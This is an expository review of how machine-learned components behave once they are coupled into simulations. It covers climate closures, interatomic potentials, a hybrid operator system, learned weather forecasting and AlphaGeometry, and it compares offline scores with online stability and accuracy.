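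| Confidence loss | The network also predicts the size of its own error | One run crashed in the fourth year, and one had large temperature errors throughout |
| Difference loss | Training also penalises wrong differences between neighbouring levels | One run crashed in the fifth year |
| Multirepresentation | The network receives each vertical profile scaled in three ways | Ten runs crashed or drifted badly |
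| Expanded variables | The network receives more inputs | The three Squeezeformer runs crashed within ten days, and two of the three runs with the Pao design did not finish |

By this count, about 21 of the 90 runs failed. Lin and colleagues consider the stability of the rest a milestone, because earlier networks that handled the full cloud physics were often unstable. Some of this stability came from a fixed formula, used in every run, that divides cloud water into liquid and ice according to temperature. Earlier work had shown that this formula improves stability.

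Some of the clearest evidence that offline scores can fail to predict a crash comes from networks that differed only in their random seed. Their offline scores were almost identical, but in the confidence loss configuration, one Pao network crashed in its fourth year and the other two did not.

The expanded configuration gave the networks the rates of change from the two previous steps, the heating and moistening caused by large-scale winds, and the latitude. These inputs raised the offline scores of all six designs, but their online effects varied. ConvNeXt, which had drifted badly in the standard configuration, now had the lowest temperature error of any design, and the U-Net stayed stable. The Squeezeformer had the best offline scores and had run without drift on the standard inputs, but with the expanded inputs it crashed within ten simulated days, sooner than any other design.

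Lin and colleagues do not know why. They note that the Squeezeformer and the Pao design both contain transformer layers, which can link distant levels of a column, and ask whether such layers learn patterns that have no physical basis and break down online. Another possible reason is that the previous rates of change come from the reference simulation during training but from the network itself in a coupled run, which gives errors a second way back into the network.

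The researchers measured online error by comparing averages over months or years with those from the original simulation, since individual weather systems soon diverge. For each variable, the best of the 90 runs had an error 8 to 20 per cent lower than the previous best. But these results came from different networks, and no network improved on the previous best for every variable. Only one of the 90 runs improved on it for moisture, and that run used the old U-Net design.

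Average errors followed a much more regular pattern than crashes did. Offline, all the designs made the air too moist near the surface in the tropics and too dry higher up, and these errors grew as rain got heavier. Online, nearly all the runs were too warm at high altitude over the poles, and all the designs left too little water vapour in the tropical atmosphere. Since offline errors accumulate from step to step, Lin and colleagues suspect that the shared offline errors cause the shared online ones. They suggest penalising average bias directly during training.

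The shared errors may partly reflect the shared training procedure. The top two teams' original predictions did not have the same biases in cloud water, perhaps because those teams had not used the formula for separating liquid from ice. The extra inputs also removed most of the bias in heating.

A memory leak in the software connecting the networks to the climate model, unrelated to the networks' accuracy, stopped 10 of the 18 runs in the expanded configuration during their fifth year. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the configurations over four years.

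The experiment judged networks against the original simulation with its embedded cloud simulators, which has known biases, so a perfect score would mean reproducing those biases too. The columns are also about 11.5 degrees across, or nearly 1,300 kilometres at the equator, whereas the climate models used for long-term projections often have grids of 100 kilometres or less. Sea surface temperatures followed a fixed annual cycle close to today's, so the ocean could not warm or cool in response to the network's errors. Three seeds are also few, given that Lin and colleagues note that reliably detecting differences in online behaviour can take around 100 runs.

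### Ten years with learned cloud physics

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, used a finer grid than the previous experiment and compared their results with observations. They replaced the cloud microphysics in the ICON climate model with a network. Microphysics covers how droplets and ice particles form, grow, melt and fall. They trained the network on 12 simulated days from a global ICON run with a 5-kilometre grid, after averaging the data to the 80-kilometre grid of the climate runs.

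At each step, the network receives a single grid cell's pressure, temperature and amounts of water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail). One part of the network predicts whether any microphysics is taking place in the cell, and in 81 per cent of cells there is none. If there is some, another part predicts how fast the temperature and the amounts of the six forms of water are changing. Fixed rules correct these rates before ICON applies them. A conventional closure still handles convection.

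The network occasionally predicted small negative amounts of water, although the training data contained none, and these crashed the ICON simulations within days. A fixed rule that set them to zero allowed runs of several years. Sarauer and colleagues then added a rule that kept each rate within the range found in the training data for similar conditions, and the simulation ran for the full ten years. The rules typically changed fewer than 0.1 per cent of grid points at any step, and errors that rare have little effect on an average offline score.

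The researchers also tried a rule that sounded just as reasonable, forcing the total mass of water in each cell to stay constant. The runs remained stable but had clouds at the wrong heights. Rain and snow fall from one cell to the next, so the conventional scheme conserves water over a whole column rather than within each cell.

The training data mattered too. The team removed physically impossible samples and added two million with unusually large rates of change, so that the network had more practice with extremes. Adding too many made it predict extremes too often, which destabilised the coupled runs. The team also varied the number of training samples and the size of the network. In order of offline score, the results were:

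| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Length of stable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.6735 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.6812 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.6937 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,248 | 0.7016 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.7133 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.7215 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.7328 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 1,345,560 | 0.7414 | At least 10 years |
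| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.7421 | At least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,248 | 0.7461 | At least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. Their results support the narrower claim that a modeller could not tell from the offline score alone whether it was high enough for a stable run. Within this one family of networks, a higher score nearly always went with a longer run, and only the networks that lasted 1.3 and 2 years are out of order. But the network that failed after six years scored 0.7328, less than 0.01 below one that lasted at least ten. The paper also gives only one run length for each network, and the effect of random seeds in the 90-network experiment suggests that repeating the runs could change some of these lengths.

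Short online tests can miss problems that develop slowly. A test of a few weeks would have shown little wrong with the network that failed after 1.3 years. Its simulation gradually became too cold near the poles and too warm in the tropics, and these errors reinforced each other until the model crashed.

Ten years without a crash did not make the climate more accurate. Before the final runs, the researchers tuned both the learned and the conventional versions of ICON to match observed clouds and radiation. The global averages for 1979 to 1988 were:

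| | Conventional | Learned | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface air temperature (kelvin) | 287.3 | 287.2 | 287.2 |
| Precipitation (millimetres per day) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Cloud cover (per cent) | 64.4 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| Effect of clouds on sunlight (watts per square metre) | −51.3 | −57.6 | −50.7 |

The close match in temperature is weak evidence because both versions used prescribed sea surface temperatures. Clouds are a better test of a cloud scheme, and the learned version did worse on them. It also placed them badly. Its map of cloud cover had an R² of −0.57, which means that using the observed average everywhere would have been closer to the observations.

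The training data may explain part of this. After tuning, the two versions matched January observations equally well, but the learned version's mismatch in July was more than twice as large. The 12 training days were all in the northern winter. Sarauer and colleagues suggest that the network was fitted too closely to winter conditions, which adding summer data could test. They also suspect that tuning partly hid the excess cloud by adjusting other parts of ICON, another case of one error compensating for another.

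The learned version was also slower, taking 4.5 hours per simulated year instead of 1.5, because the network handled cells one at a time and nobody had optimised the code. The speed could improve a great deal, but for now the main achievement is that the simulation keeps running.

### Training inside the loop

All these networks were trained offline. When a coupled run failed, researchers changed the data or the rules and retrained the networks. Online training instead makes the coupled run part of the training.

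Let s(n) be the state of the simulation after n steps, c the closure, θ its adjustable weights and G one step of the solver. Then:

s(n+1) = G(s(n), c(s(n), θ))

Offline training adjusts θ to bring the output of c closer to stored correct values, one step at a time. Online training runs the loop for several steps, compares the resulting state with a reference, and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. To do so, the training program needs to know how a small change in θ alters the final state. The chain rule gives this for each step:

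ds(n+1)/dθ = [∂G/∂s + (∂G/∂c)(∂c/∂s)] ds(n)/dθ + (∂G/∂c)(∂c/∂θ)

The last term is the effect of θ on the current step. The bracket carries forward the effect of θ on all earlier steps and corresponds to the amplification factor λ in the simple feedback formula. Offline training never calculates the bracket, so it can reduce the error added at each step but does not control how that error grows.

For example, suppose closure A adds an error of 0.001 per step and has a λ of 1.01, and closure B adds 0.002 and has a λ of 0.99. Offline training would select A, because it adds half as much error per step. After 100 steps, the total error is 0.170 with A and 0.127 with B, so online training over 100 steps would select B. Online training over 50 steps would still select A, because B's total error becomes smaller only after about 70 steps. The benefit of online training therefore depends on using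 enough steps, and longer runs need more memory and computing.

Online training usually needs differentiable code because ∂G/∂s and ∂G/∂c are derivatives of the solver. Tools such as PyTorch and JAX calculate derivatives automatically for programs written in them. Most climate models are written in Fortran that was not designed for this, and producing derivatives for all of that code would be a very large job.

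Some groups have written new models that are differentiable from the start. Lin and colleagues cite Kochkov and colleagues (2024), who trained a network and an atmospheric solver together and penalised certain systematic errors to stop them from accumulating. This approach also allows training on observations, which Lin and colleagues describe as extremely impractical or impossible with conventional Fortran models. The model from Kochkov and colleagues also produces weather forecasts, which are routinely compared with observations.

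### The loop in molecular dynamics

In the climate experiments, the network supplied part of the physics and the host model the rest, but in molecular dynamics with a learned potential, the network supplies all the forces. A short conventional program uses them to update the velocities and positions of the atoms, then sends the new positions back to the network. Many simulations also include a thermostat, which adds or removes energy to keep the temperature near a chosen value.

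Simulating a nanosecond takes a million steps of one femtosecond. If an error pushes two atoms too close together, the network has to calculate forces for an arrangement unlike any in its training data. A bad force can then throw the atoms apart and end the simulation.

### Five potentials for one nanocrystal

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026) tested five potentials on a cadmium selenide particle about 2 nanometres wide. The particle had 149 atoms, including a partial coating of chlorine, and many of them lay at or near the surface, where bonds can stretch and rearrange.

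The researchers generated reference data by simulating the particle with density functional theory (DFT), a widely used quantum method, for 7.5 picoseconds at 300 kelvin, which gave 3,000 structures. They trained each potential on 1,000 of these and measured its force error on the other 2,000. They then ran simulations of up to a nanosecond and counted a potential as stable if its simulation finished without a numerical failure and stayed within preset limits on the forces and the particle's shape.

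For potentials that failed, they tried active learning. They trained ten versions of the potential on different parts of the data and looked for structures where the versions predicted different forces. They calculated the forces for a selection of these structures with DFT, added the results to the training data, and retrained the potential.

| Potential | Force error on held-out structures (meV per ångström) | Structures added | Outcome |
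|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | Unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | Stable for 1 nanosecond |
| NequIP | 28 | None | Stable for 1 nanosecond |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | Unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | Several rounds | Failed within 40 picoseconds |

Allegro had less than half the force error of NequIP, but NequIP was stable from the start and Allegro was still unstable after 95 additions. Offline accuracy was of some use, since SchNet had by far the largest error and failed soonest, but it did not correctly rank the other four models by stability.

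The choice of held-out structures helps to explain this. All 2,000 came from the same 7.5-picosecond simulation as the training data, so they contained little that was new and tested accuracy only close to that data. A nanosecond is 133 times longer and gives the surface far more time to reach unfamiliar arrangements, where accuracy was untested but still affected stability.

Some potentials were harder to classify as stable or unstable than others. SchNet clearly broke down. The published evidence that PaiNN and Allegro were unstable is mainly that the ten versions repeatedly disagreed by more than a set limit, and the researchers used a tighter limit for PaiNN than for the rest. They also tested only one particle at one temperature.

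A stable run also does not show that the atoms moved correctly. DFT took about 20 seconds per step on this particle, so simulating a nanosecond would have taken more than seven months. No reference simulation of that length existed for comparison.

### Fifteen potentials on seventeen materials

Shorter simulations make such comparisons possible. In *Dyna-Mat*, Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) used DFT to produce 17 reference simulations, each up to about 21 picoseconds long, of metals, alloys, perovskites, layered compounds and molecular crystals. They then simulated the same materials with 15 foundation potentials, which are general-purpose models trained on large collections of materials. Chemists often use these models without further training.

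The comparison covered pressure, the radial distribution function and the vibrational density of states. The radial distribution function measures structure by describing how often atoms lie at each distance from one another. The vibrational density of states describes how strongly the atoms vibrate at each frequency. Gawkowski and colleagues divided the potentials into four groups by training data, from the smallest collections to the largest and most varied. The median force error fell from 166 meV per ångström in the first group to 106, 63 and 54 in the next three.

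Across the 15 potentials, lower force errors correlated strongly with lower errors in structure and vibration. The median error in vibration fell from about 25 per cent in the first group to about 17 per cent in the last. Most of the improvement in structure came between the first two groups, with little further improvement as force errors fell further.

This is compatible with the cadmium selenide result. The nanocrystal experiment compared five designs trained on the same small dataset and tested whether each would last a nanosecond of simulated time. Dyna-Mat compared several generations of models and averaged their errors over 17 materials and much shorter runs. A correlation across generations allows for exceptions. It also doesn't show that lowering the force error causes the other improvements, because newer generations tend to be better in many ways, as Gawkowski and colleagues acknowledge.

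The most striking exception was the platinum-cobalt alloy Pt₃Co. UMA-M-P1, from the group with the lowest median force error, had a structural error of 21.5 per cent on this material, on a scale where 100 per cent is as bad as treating the atoms as a gas. The worst potential in the oldest group had an error of 12.2 per cent. UMA-M-P1 also gave extreme pressures, which raised its group's average pressure error for alloys to 28 gigapascals, compared with about 3 to 5 for the older groups.

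The fault came partly from a mismatch between the potential and the simulation settings. The researchers fixed the simulated crystal at its experimental size, where the UMA models were far from their own equilibrium. When they first used a smaller UMA model to adjust the crystal to zero pressure, its simulation gave reasonable pressures. But that adjustment changes the crystal's size, so the model no longer describes the same conditions as the reference. A user who takes the experimental size from a database, as is common, would get the bad result without an error message.

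Across the whole set of potentials, pressure errors correlated poorly with force errors and did not fall steadily from the older groups to the newer ones. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect the training data, whose DFT settings were good enough for energies and forces but perhaps not for stresses, which determine the pressure. Anyone who needs a material's density or its response to compression therefore has to test pressure separately.

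As in the 90-network experiment, the reference was another calculation. It used DFT, an approximation whose results depend on the version and settings. Some of the potentials were trained on data with settings closer to those of the reference, which may have improved their scores without making their predictions more accurate for real materials.

### A test of energy conservation

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) investigated why test error sometimes fails to predict useful results. They proposed a simple online check, which is to simulate a group of atoms without a thermostat and see whether the total energy stays constant, as it should in an isolated system.

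A potential can fail by not conserving energy. Some networks predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of an energy. These forces may not correspond to any energy, so they may do net work on atoms that move around a closed path and return to where they started. The simulation then gains or loses energy on every circuit. Calculating the forces as the slope of a single energy function prevents this.

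The other problem is roughness. A simulation moves in finite steps, so it can follow the energy accurately only if the energy varies smoothly. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem for the usual time-stepping method:

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δt^N T

E is the total energy, T the length of the simulation and Δt the time step. N is the order up to which the energy function has continuous and bounded derivatives, and C and C_N are constants. The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow with time. The second is a drift that grows with time but stays tiny if N is large and C_N is not. This guarantee does not cover energy functions with sudden jumps.

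To see which design choices matter, Fu and colleagues trained versions of their own network, eSEN, with one change at a time. They ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials, each lasting 100 picoseconds, with these results:

| Change to the network | Force error on test data (meV per ångström) | Energy conserved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.96 | Yes |
| Predicts forces directly | 43.62 | No |
| Limits the number of neighbours for each atom | 44.11 | No |
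| Does not fade out distant neighbours | 44.69 | No |
| Uses 512 functions to describe distances instead of 10 | 48.29 | No |
| Uses a different type of distance function | 44.83 | Yes |

The direct version failed even though its force error was slightly lower than the original's. Limiting the number of neighbours raised the error by only 0.15, but it makes the energy jump whenever a small movement causes one atom to replace another on the neighbour list. The network also excludes atoms more than 6 ångströms away, and unless an atom's influence fades smoothly to zero by that distance, the slope or curvature of the energy changes abruptly as the atom crosses it.

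Among the versions that conserved energy, test error was a much better guide to other properties, including thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy. Both depend on the curvature of the energy as well as its slope. Suppose the error in the energy is a small ripple, a sin(kx). The force error then has amplitude ak, and the curvature error has amplitude ak². For the same force error, a potential with ripples ten times shorter has a curvature error ten times larger. The conservation test catches many potentials with short ripples or jumps, and among the rest, a low force error is more likely to mean a low curvature error.

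Published models show the same pattern. On Matbench Discovery, a set of tests for materials models, eqV2 S DeNS, which predicts forces directly, ranked second of 11 models at identifying stable materials, but its error score for thermal conductivity was 1.676. GRACE-2L-MPtrj ranked eighth at identifying stable materials but had a lower conductivity error of 0.525. eSEN ranked first on both, with a conductivity error of 0.340.

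Vibration calculations also give direct evidence of ripples. To calculate vibrations, a program moves atoms a short distance and measures how the forces change. With movements of 0.01 ångströms, the error of eqV2 S DeNS in the highest vibration frequency was 280 kelvin (a unit for frequency in this field). With movements of 0.2 ångströms, which average over short ripples, the error fell to 58 kelvin. The error of eSEN was 21 kelvin with the smaller movements.

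A potential can pass this test and still be wrong, because its own energy can stay constant while the reference energy changes, as Kang and colleagues showed. The test also has to run without a thermostat, because a thermostat would remove the surplus energy and hide a drift. The nanocrystal simulations all used a thermostat, so their stability does not show that the potentials conserved energy.

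In Dyna-Mat, Gawkowski and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between potentials' thermal conductivity scores and their errors in structure and vibration. Thermal conductivity depends on how atoms vibrate, so a potential that predicts it well should also do well in simulations at realistic temperatures. Force error and the score for identifying stable materials both correlated more strongly with the errors. The researchers attribute the conductivity score's weaker correlation to noise in the score, which changes with how far the program moves the atoms.

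## Comparisons of a single network with a combination of parts

Supporters of hybrid pipelines claim that a system made of parts handles unfamiliar conditions better than a single network, and that its failures are easier to trace. The climate and molecular experiments do not settle these claims, because they mostly compared learned components with one another. A proper test needs to compare a single network with a combination of parts on the same problem.

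### HyCOP's modules and schedule

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test with HyCOP, which has a set of modules called a dictionary. Each module advances one physical process for any length of time and can be a conventional solver or a trained network. The advection-diffusion-reaction equation uses three modules, one per process.

A network with only 50 to 100 adjustable parameters, called the policy, selects which modules to run and sets their order and duration. Its inputs are the requested time and a few summary numbers, such as how much the concentration varies, the Péclet number (the strength of advection relative to diffusion) and the Damköhler number (the strength of reaction relative to transport).

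Conventional solvers often do not supply the derivatives that normal network training needs, so Zhao and colleagues trained the policy by trial and error. In each of 200 rounds, the training program tried 500 random changes to the parameters, each in both directions, and moved the parameters towards the changes that reduced the error.

In the paper's worked example, the current has speed 2.0, the diffusion coefficient is 0.1, the reaction rate is 1.0, and the user wants the concentration at time 0.5. The policy returns a program of four steps:

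1. Advection for 0.20
2. Diffusion for 0.06
3. Advection for 0.16
4. Reaction for 0.08

The program's durations add up to 0.5, but Lie–Trotter or Strang splitting would run each of the three processes for a total of 0.5, because they act at the same time. Unless the modules rescale time internally, the program moves the chemical 0.36 × 2.0 = 0.72 units, while the current would move it 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 units.

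Let u be the correct answer, Ψ̂ the answer HyCOP gives, and Ψ the answer the same program would give if every module were exact. Then:

‖u − Ψ̂‖ ≤ ‖u − Ψ‖ + ‖Ψ − Ψ̂‖

The term ‖u − Ψ‖ is the splitting error, which comes from the schedule, and ‖Ψ − Ψ̂‖ is the part error, which comes from the modules. If the dictionary lacks a process, the bound gains another term for the omission. Each term has a different remedy: changing the schedule, improving a module or adding one. Zhao and colleagues' proof that the splitting error shrinks with the step length covers only schedules of a definite order, which give every process the full time. For programs like the one above, the evidence for the schedule is measured errors.

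### Performance under unfamiliar conditions

Zhao and colleagues trained HyCOP and several single networks on the same 10,000 examples of each problem. They then tested them on new examples from the same ranges and on shifted ones, with different gravity, faster currents, sharper fronts or stronger reactions. In these tests, all of HyCOP's modules were conventional solvers. The errors, relative to the size of the correct answer, were:

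| | Shallow water, familiar | Shallow water, shifted | Advection, diffusion and reaction, familiar | Advection, diffusion and reaction, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 7.5% | 35.4% | 3.2% | 18.9% |
| HyCOP | 2.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

A harder test simulated a dam break, with solid walls, a shock (a sudden jump in water height) and a grid 100 times larger than before. The systems had handled only smooth water surfaces with periodic boundaries, where water leaving one side re-enters at the opposite side.

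| System | Error in water height | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single network that advances step by step | 38.4% | 0.35 |
| Poseidon, a large pretrained network | 46.2% | 3.39 |
| HyCOP with its original periodic boundary module | 3.8% | 1.40 |
| HyCOP with a wall module | 1.0% | 1.36 |

Replacing the boundary module required no retraining. Because nothing else changed, the result also shows that the wrong boundary caused about three quarters of HyCOP's remaining error. This check can't be run on a single network, because it has no boundary module to replace.

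These results support both claims, but they compare solvers with networks as much as they compare a combination with a single model. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues replaced HyCOP's solvers with networks, each trained on its own process:

| System, on advection, diffusion and reaction | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| HyCOP with three solvers | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| HyCOP with a network for advection and diffusion, and a solver for reaction | 3.8% | 13.6% |
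| HyCOP with three networks | 2.4% | 39.0% |
| Best single network | 3.2% | 18.9% |
| Worst single network | 15.8% | 28.2% |

With three learned modules, HyCOP did worse under shifted conditions than all of the single networks. Its robustness therefore came mostly from the solvers, not from dividing the problem into parts. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the policies for the learned modules were trained on 120 examples instead of 10,000. Some of the 39 per cent may come from a poor schedule, although the schedule worked well enough under familiar conditions.

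The learned schedule also needs to be tested separately. On a compressible flow problem, HyCOP had an error of 0.040, while fixed Strang splitting with the same solvers had an error of 0.076, so the learned schedule nearly halved the error. DeepONet, a single network, had an error of 0.079, about the same as the fixed schedule. That test used only familiar conditions, and Zhao and colleagues give no fixed-schedule result for the dam break, where Strang splitting with the same solvers might have done just as well as HyCOP.

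### Recovering a missing process

Zhao and colleagues next trained the systems on advection and diffusion alone, then tested them on data that also included a reaction. With this incomplete physics, the combination, HyCOP, had an average error of 18.1 per cent, about the same as two single networks (18.1 and 18.6 per cent).

HyCOP's advantage was that it could be repaired by adding a module. Its errors concentrated where the reaction was strong, which suggested that the reaction was missing from its dictionary. To calculate the missing rate of change, the researchers ran two simulators from the same state for a time of 0.01, one with the reaction and one without, and divided the difference between the results by 0.01. They trained a network to predict this rate, using states from 120 simulations, and added the network as a third module. After they retrained only the policy, the error fell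 from 18.1 to 4.4 per cent.

The researchers knew in advance that a reaction was missing and had a simulator that included it. A scientist studying an unknown process would need measurements frequent enough to reveal its rate. The researchers did not train the single networks further on the same 120 simulations, so the experiment does not show that repairing HyCOP takes less data than updating one network. A blind test, in which one team removes a process and another tries to identify it, would be better evidence that failures are easier to trace.

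HyCOP's programs are also not a reliable list of the physical processes in a problem. When a reaction module was added for the shallow water problem, which has no reaction, the policy assigned 3.5 per cent of the time to it, and the error fell slightly, from 2.40 to 2.30 per cent.

The method does not suit equations that cannot be divided naturally into processes, and Zhao and colleagues recommend single networks for those. For chaotic equations, such as the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, growing errors soon make the error bound useless, so the researchers compared only long-run statistics. The theory also assumes smooth solutions, so it does not cover the shock in the dam break, though HyCOP's measured error there was small.

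### Weather forecasts from a single network

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence for single networks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called IFS and a learned one called AIFS. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the process with its own output. It has no separate modules for clouds, wind or radiation.

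AIFS now outperforms IFS on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower for forecasts several days ahead. Its rain and snow forecasts were about 10 per cent better, which means that AIFS could forecast half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also made fewer large errors in temperature, especially in stable winter weather, where a combination of well-understood physical parts might seem safer.

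Both centres also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different states and show the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF found that the ensemble version of AIFS improved on the IFS ensemble by up to 25 per cent, but its temperature forecasts were worse at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, about 16 kilometres up. Compared with weather station measurements, its surface temperature forecasts were better throughout the forecast period and its precipitation forecasts were better in the first half, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

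ECMWF designed version 2 of AIFS to run alongside an upgraded IFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that AIFS v2's errors in wave height, measured against satellite observations, are about 10 per cent lower than those of the upgraded IFS. The single-forecast version gained three days of skill over its predecessor at 50 and 100 hectopascals.

The physical model, IFS, still does better on the strength of tropical cyclones. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS predicts their positions more accurately than IFS but makes them too weak. Storms outside the tropics show a similar pattern. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 1,000 such storms in seven learned models. The models predicted the storms' tracks about as well as IFS for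 up to ten days, but had a persistent bias in intensity.

Other learned models have largely overcome this weakness. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google's model gave the best intensity forecasts for most periods in the 2025 hurricane season, ahead of the official US forecast, and that the global physical models did worst. WeatherNext Cyclones is a learned model trained on records of past cyclones as well as global weather data. According to its developers' summary in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, it was a day or more ahead of leading operational models on track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025. A combination has since regained the lead on intensity. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026,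 a consensus of several models had the lowest errors and Google's model was level with the official forecast.

These forecasts also depend on a physical model. AIFS starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short IFS forecast. When ECMWF tested the upgraded analysis with the first version of AIFS, errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent. The new analysis was better, but it differed from the one used to train AIFS. Clare and colleagues corrected this by training version 2 on some of the new data, although forecasts for the Arctic remained slightly less accurate.

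That failure is relevant to the second claim, about tracing. Schuler and colleagues propose checkpoints between components that inspect what passes through, apply stated rules and keep a record, so that engineers have to retest only the nearby parts after a change. The new analysis would have passed a check of format and units, and only a check of its statistics could have caught the problem. The proposal allows statistical checks for learned components, but Schuler and colleagues have not tested it in an experiment.

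A single network can also have physical faults that its forecast scores do not reveal. The first version of AIFS misrepresented the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and made the vertical winds too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected this, but Clare and colleagues found that the correction did not lead directly to better scores.

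### Pooling learned and physical forecasts

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a learned ensemble, a physical one and a combination of the two. The physical ensemble, GEFS, has 31 forecasts. The learned ensemble, AIGEFS, has another 31 and uses the same starting states. HGEFS pools all 62. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, compared them:

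| Ensemble | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GEFS (physical) | Better hurricane intensity than HGEFS | Behind HGEFS on all major weather fields |
| AIGEFS (learned) | Needs about 9% of the computing of GEFS | Behind HGEFS on all major weather fields |
| HGEFS (both) | Best on temperature, wind and upper-air fields; better hurricane tracks | Worse hurricane intensity than GEFS; needs both ensembles |

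NOAA's accounts of how well the learned ensemble performs vary. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues called its performance comparable to that of GEFS. Two months later, a NOAA release in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) credited it with 18 to 24 more hours of skill than GEFS, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports one extra day. In all three accounts, HGEFS outperforms both of the ensembles it combines.

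NOAA also has a learned model, AIGFS, that produces a single forecast and needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing used by its physical counterpart, GFS. Shi (2026) found that AIGFS gave a statistically significant improvement over GFS in predicting geopotential height, which describes the pattern of high and low pressure aloft.

Pooling can reduce error because the forecasts' errors partly cancel. If two forecasts have errors of equal size σ and correlation ρ, their average has an error of σ√((1 + ρ)/2). With a correlation of 0.8, the average's error is 5 per cent lower than that of either forecast alone. Pooling also increases the number of forecasts, but this matters less. In an ideal ensemble, where the real weather behaves like one more member, going from 31 members to 62 lowers the error of the average by only 0.8 per cent. Most of any larger gain would have to come from differences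 between the errors of the learned and physical forecasts.

Averaging does not remove a bias that runs in the same direction in both sets of forecasts. Suppose the physical forecasts make a hurricane 10 knots too weak and the learned ones make it 20 knots too weak. The pooled average is 15 knots too weak, worse than the physical forecasts alone. This matches the pattern NOAA found, and forecasters can trace the bias easily because each set is also available separately.

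### Removing a part from a hybrid weather model

When the parts do not run separately, researchers can look for the one that does the work by removing each in turn. This is called an ablation, and researchers also use it on agents that operate simulators. The result can depend on how long the test lasts, as a hybrid model of the atmosphere shows in Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*. For each small region, the model computes the weather six hours ahead as:

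v = W_p p + W_r r

Here p is the forecast from SPEEDY, a simple physical model with a grid spacing of about 300 kilometres, and r is the state of a large network with fixed random connections. Training sets only the weights W_p and W_r. Setting W_p to zero leaves a purely learned model, and setting W_r to zero leaves SPEEDY with a fitted linear correction.

Each reduced version beat plain SPEEDY in short forecasts. The purely learned model did so for up to three days on temperature and five on humidity. SPEEDY with its correction did so on all variables for up to five days, and did almost as well as the full hybrid on everything except temperature. Beyond five days, the version without the network became unrealistic and then unstable, while the full hybrid stayed stable in runs of up to 70 years. A five-day test would miss this difference and make the network's contribution look small.

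### AlphaGeometry and its language model

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, solves geometry problems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules of deduction to a diagram until it proves the goal or runs out of new facts. If it finds no proof, a language model suggests an extra point, such as the midpoint of a segment, and the engine runs again. The language model learned from 100 million computer-generated examples.

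The usual test has 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. Results on it appear in Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*:

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with fixed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 |
| A newer engine with randomly chosen points | 25 |
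| HAGeo: the newer engine with hand-written rules | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 |

Removing the language model cuts the score from 24 to 15, but random points, chosen without a neural network, did as well as the language model. Much of the gain of nine solutions may therefore come from adding many points and running the engine again. An ablation that only removes a part cannot reveal this, so it also needs to replace the part with something simple.

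HAGeo's rules use the diagram's coordinates to find midpoints, intersections, reflections and similar points that lie on another line or circle. For example, they may show that the midpoint between a triangle's corner and its orthocentre (where the three altitudes meet) lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. The program picks some of these points at random and gives them to the engine, making up to 4,096 such attempts per problem. The engine must still prove that a point lies on the line or circle before using that fact.

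The comparison with AlphaGeometry changes both the engine and the source of the points. The newer engine averaged 1.75 seconds on these problems, compared with 42.77 for the older one, and it can reason about two constructions that produce the same point. Duan and colleagues did not run AlphaGeometry's language model with the newer engine, so the model's suggestions might still beat random ones on that engine. The random and hand-written versions use the same engine, so the difference between 25 and 28 is a fairer measure of how much the hand-written rules help.

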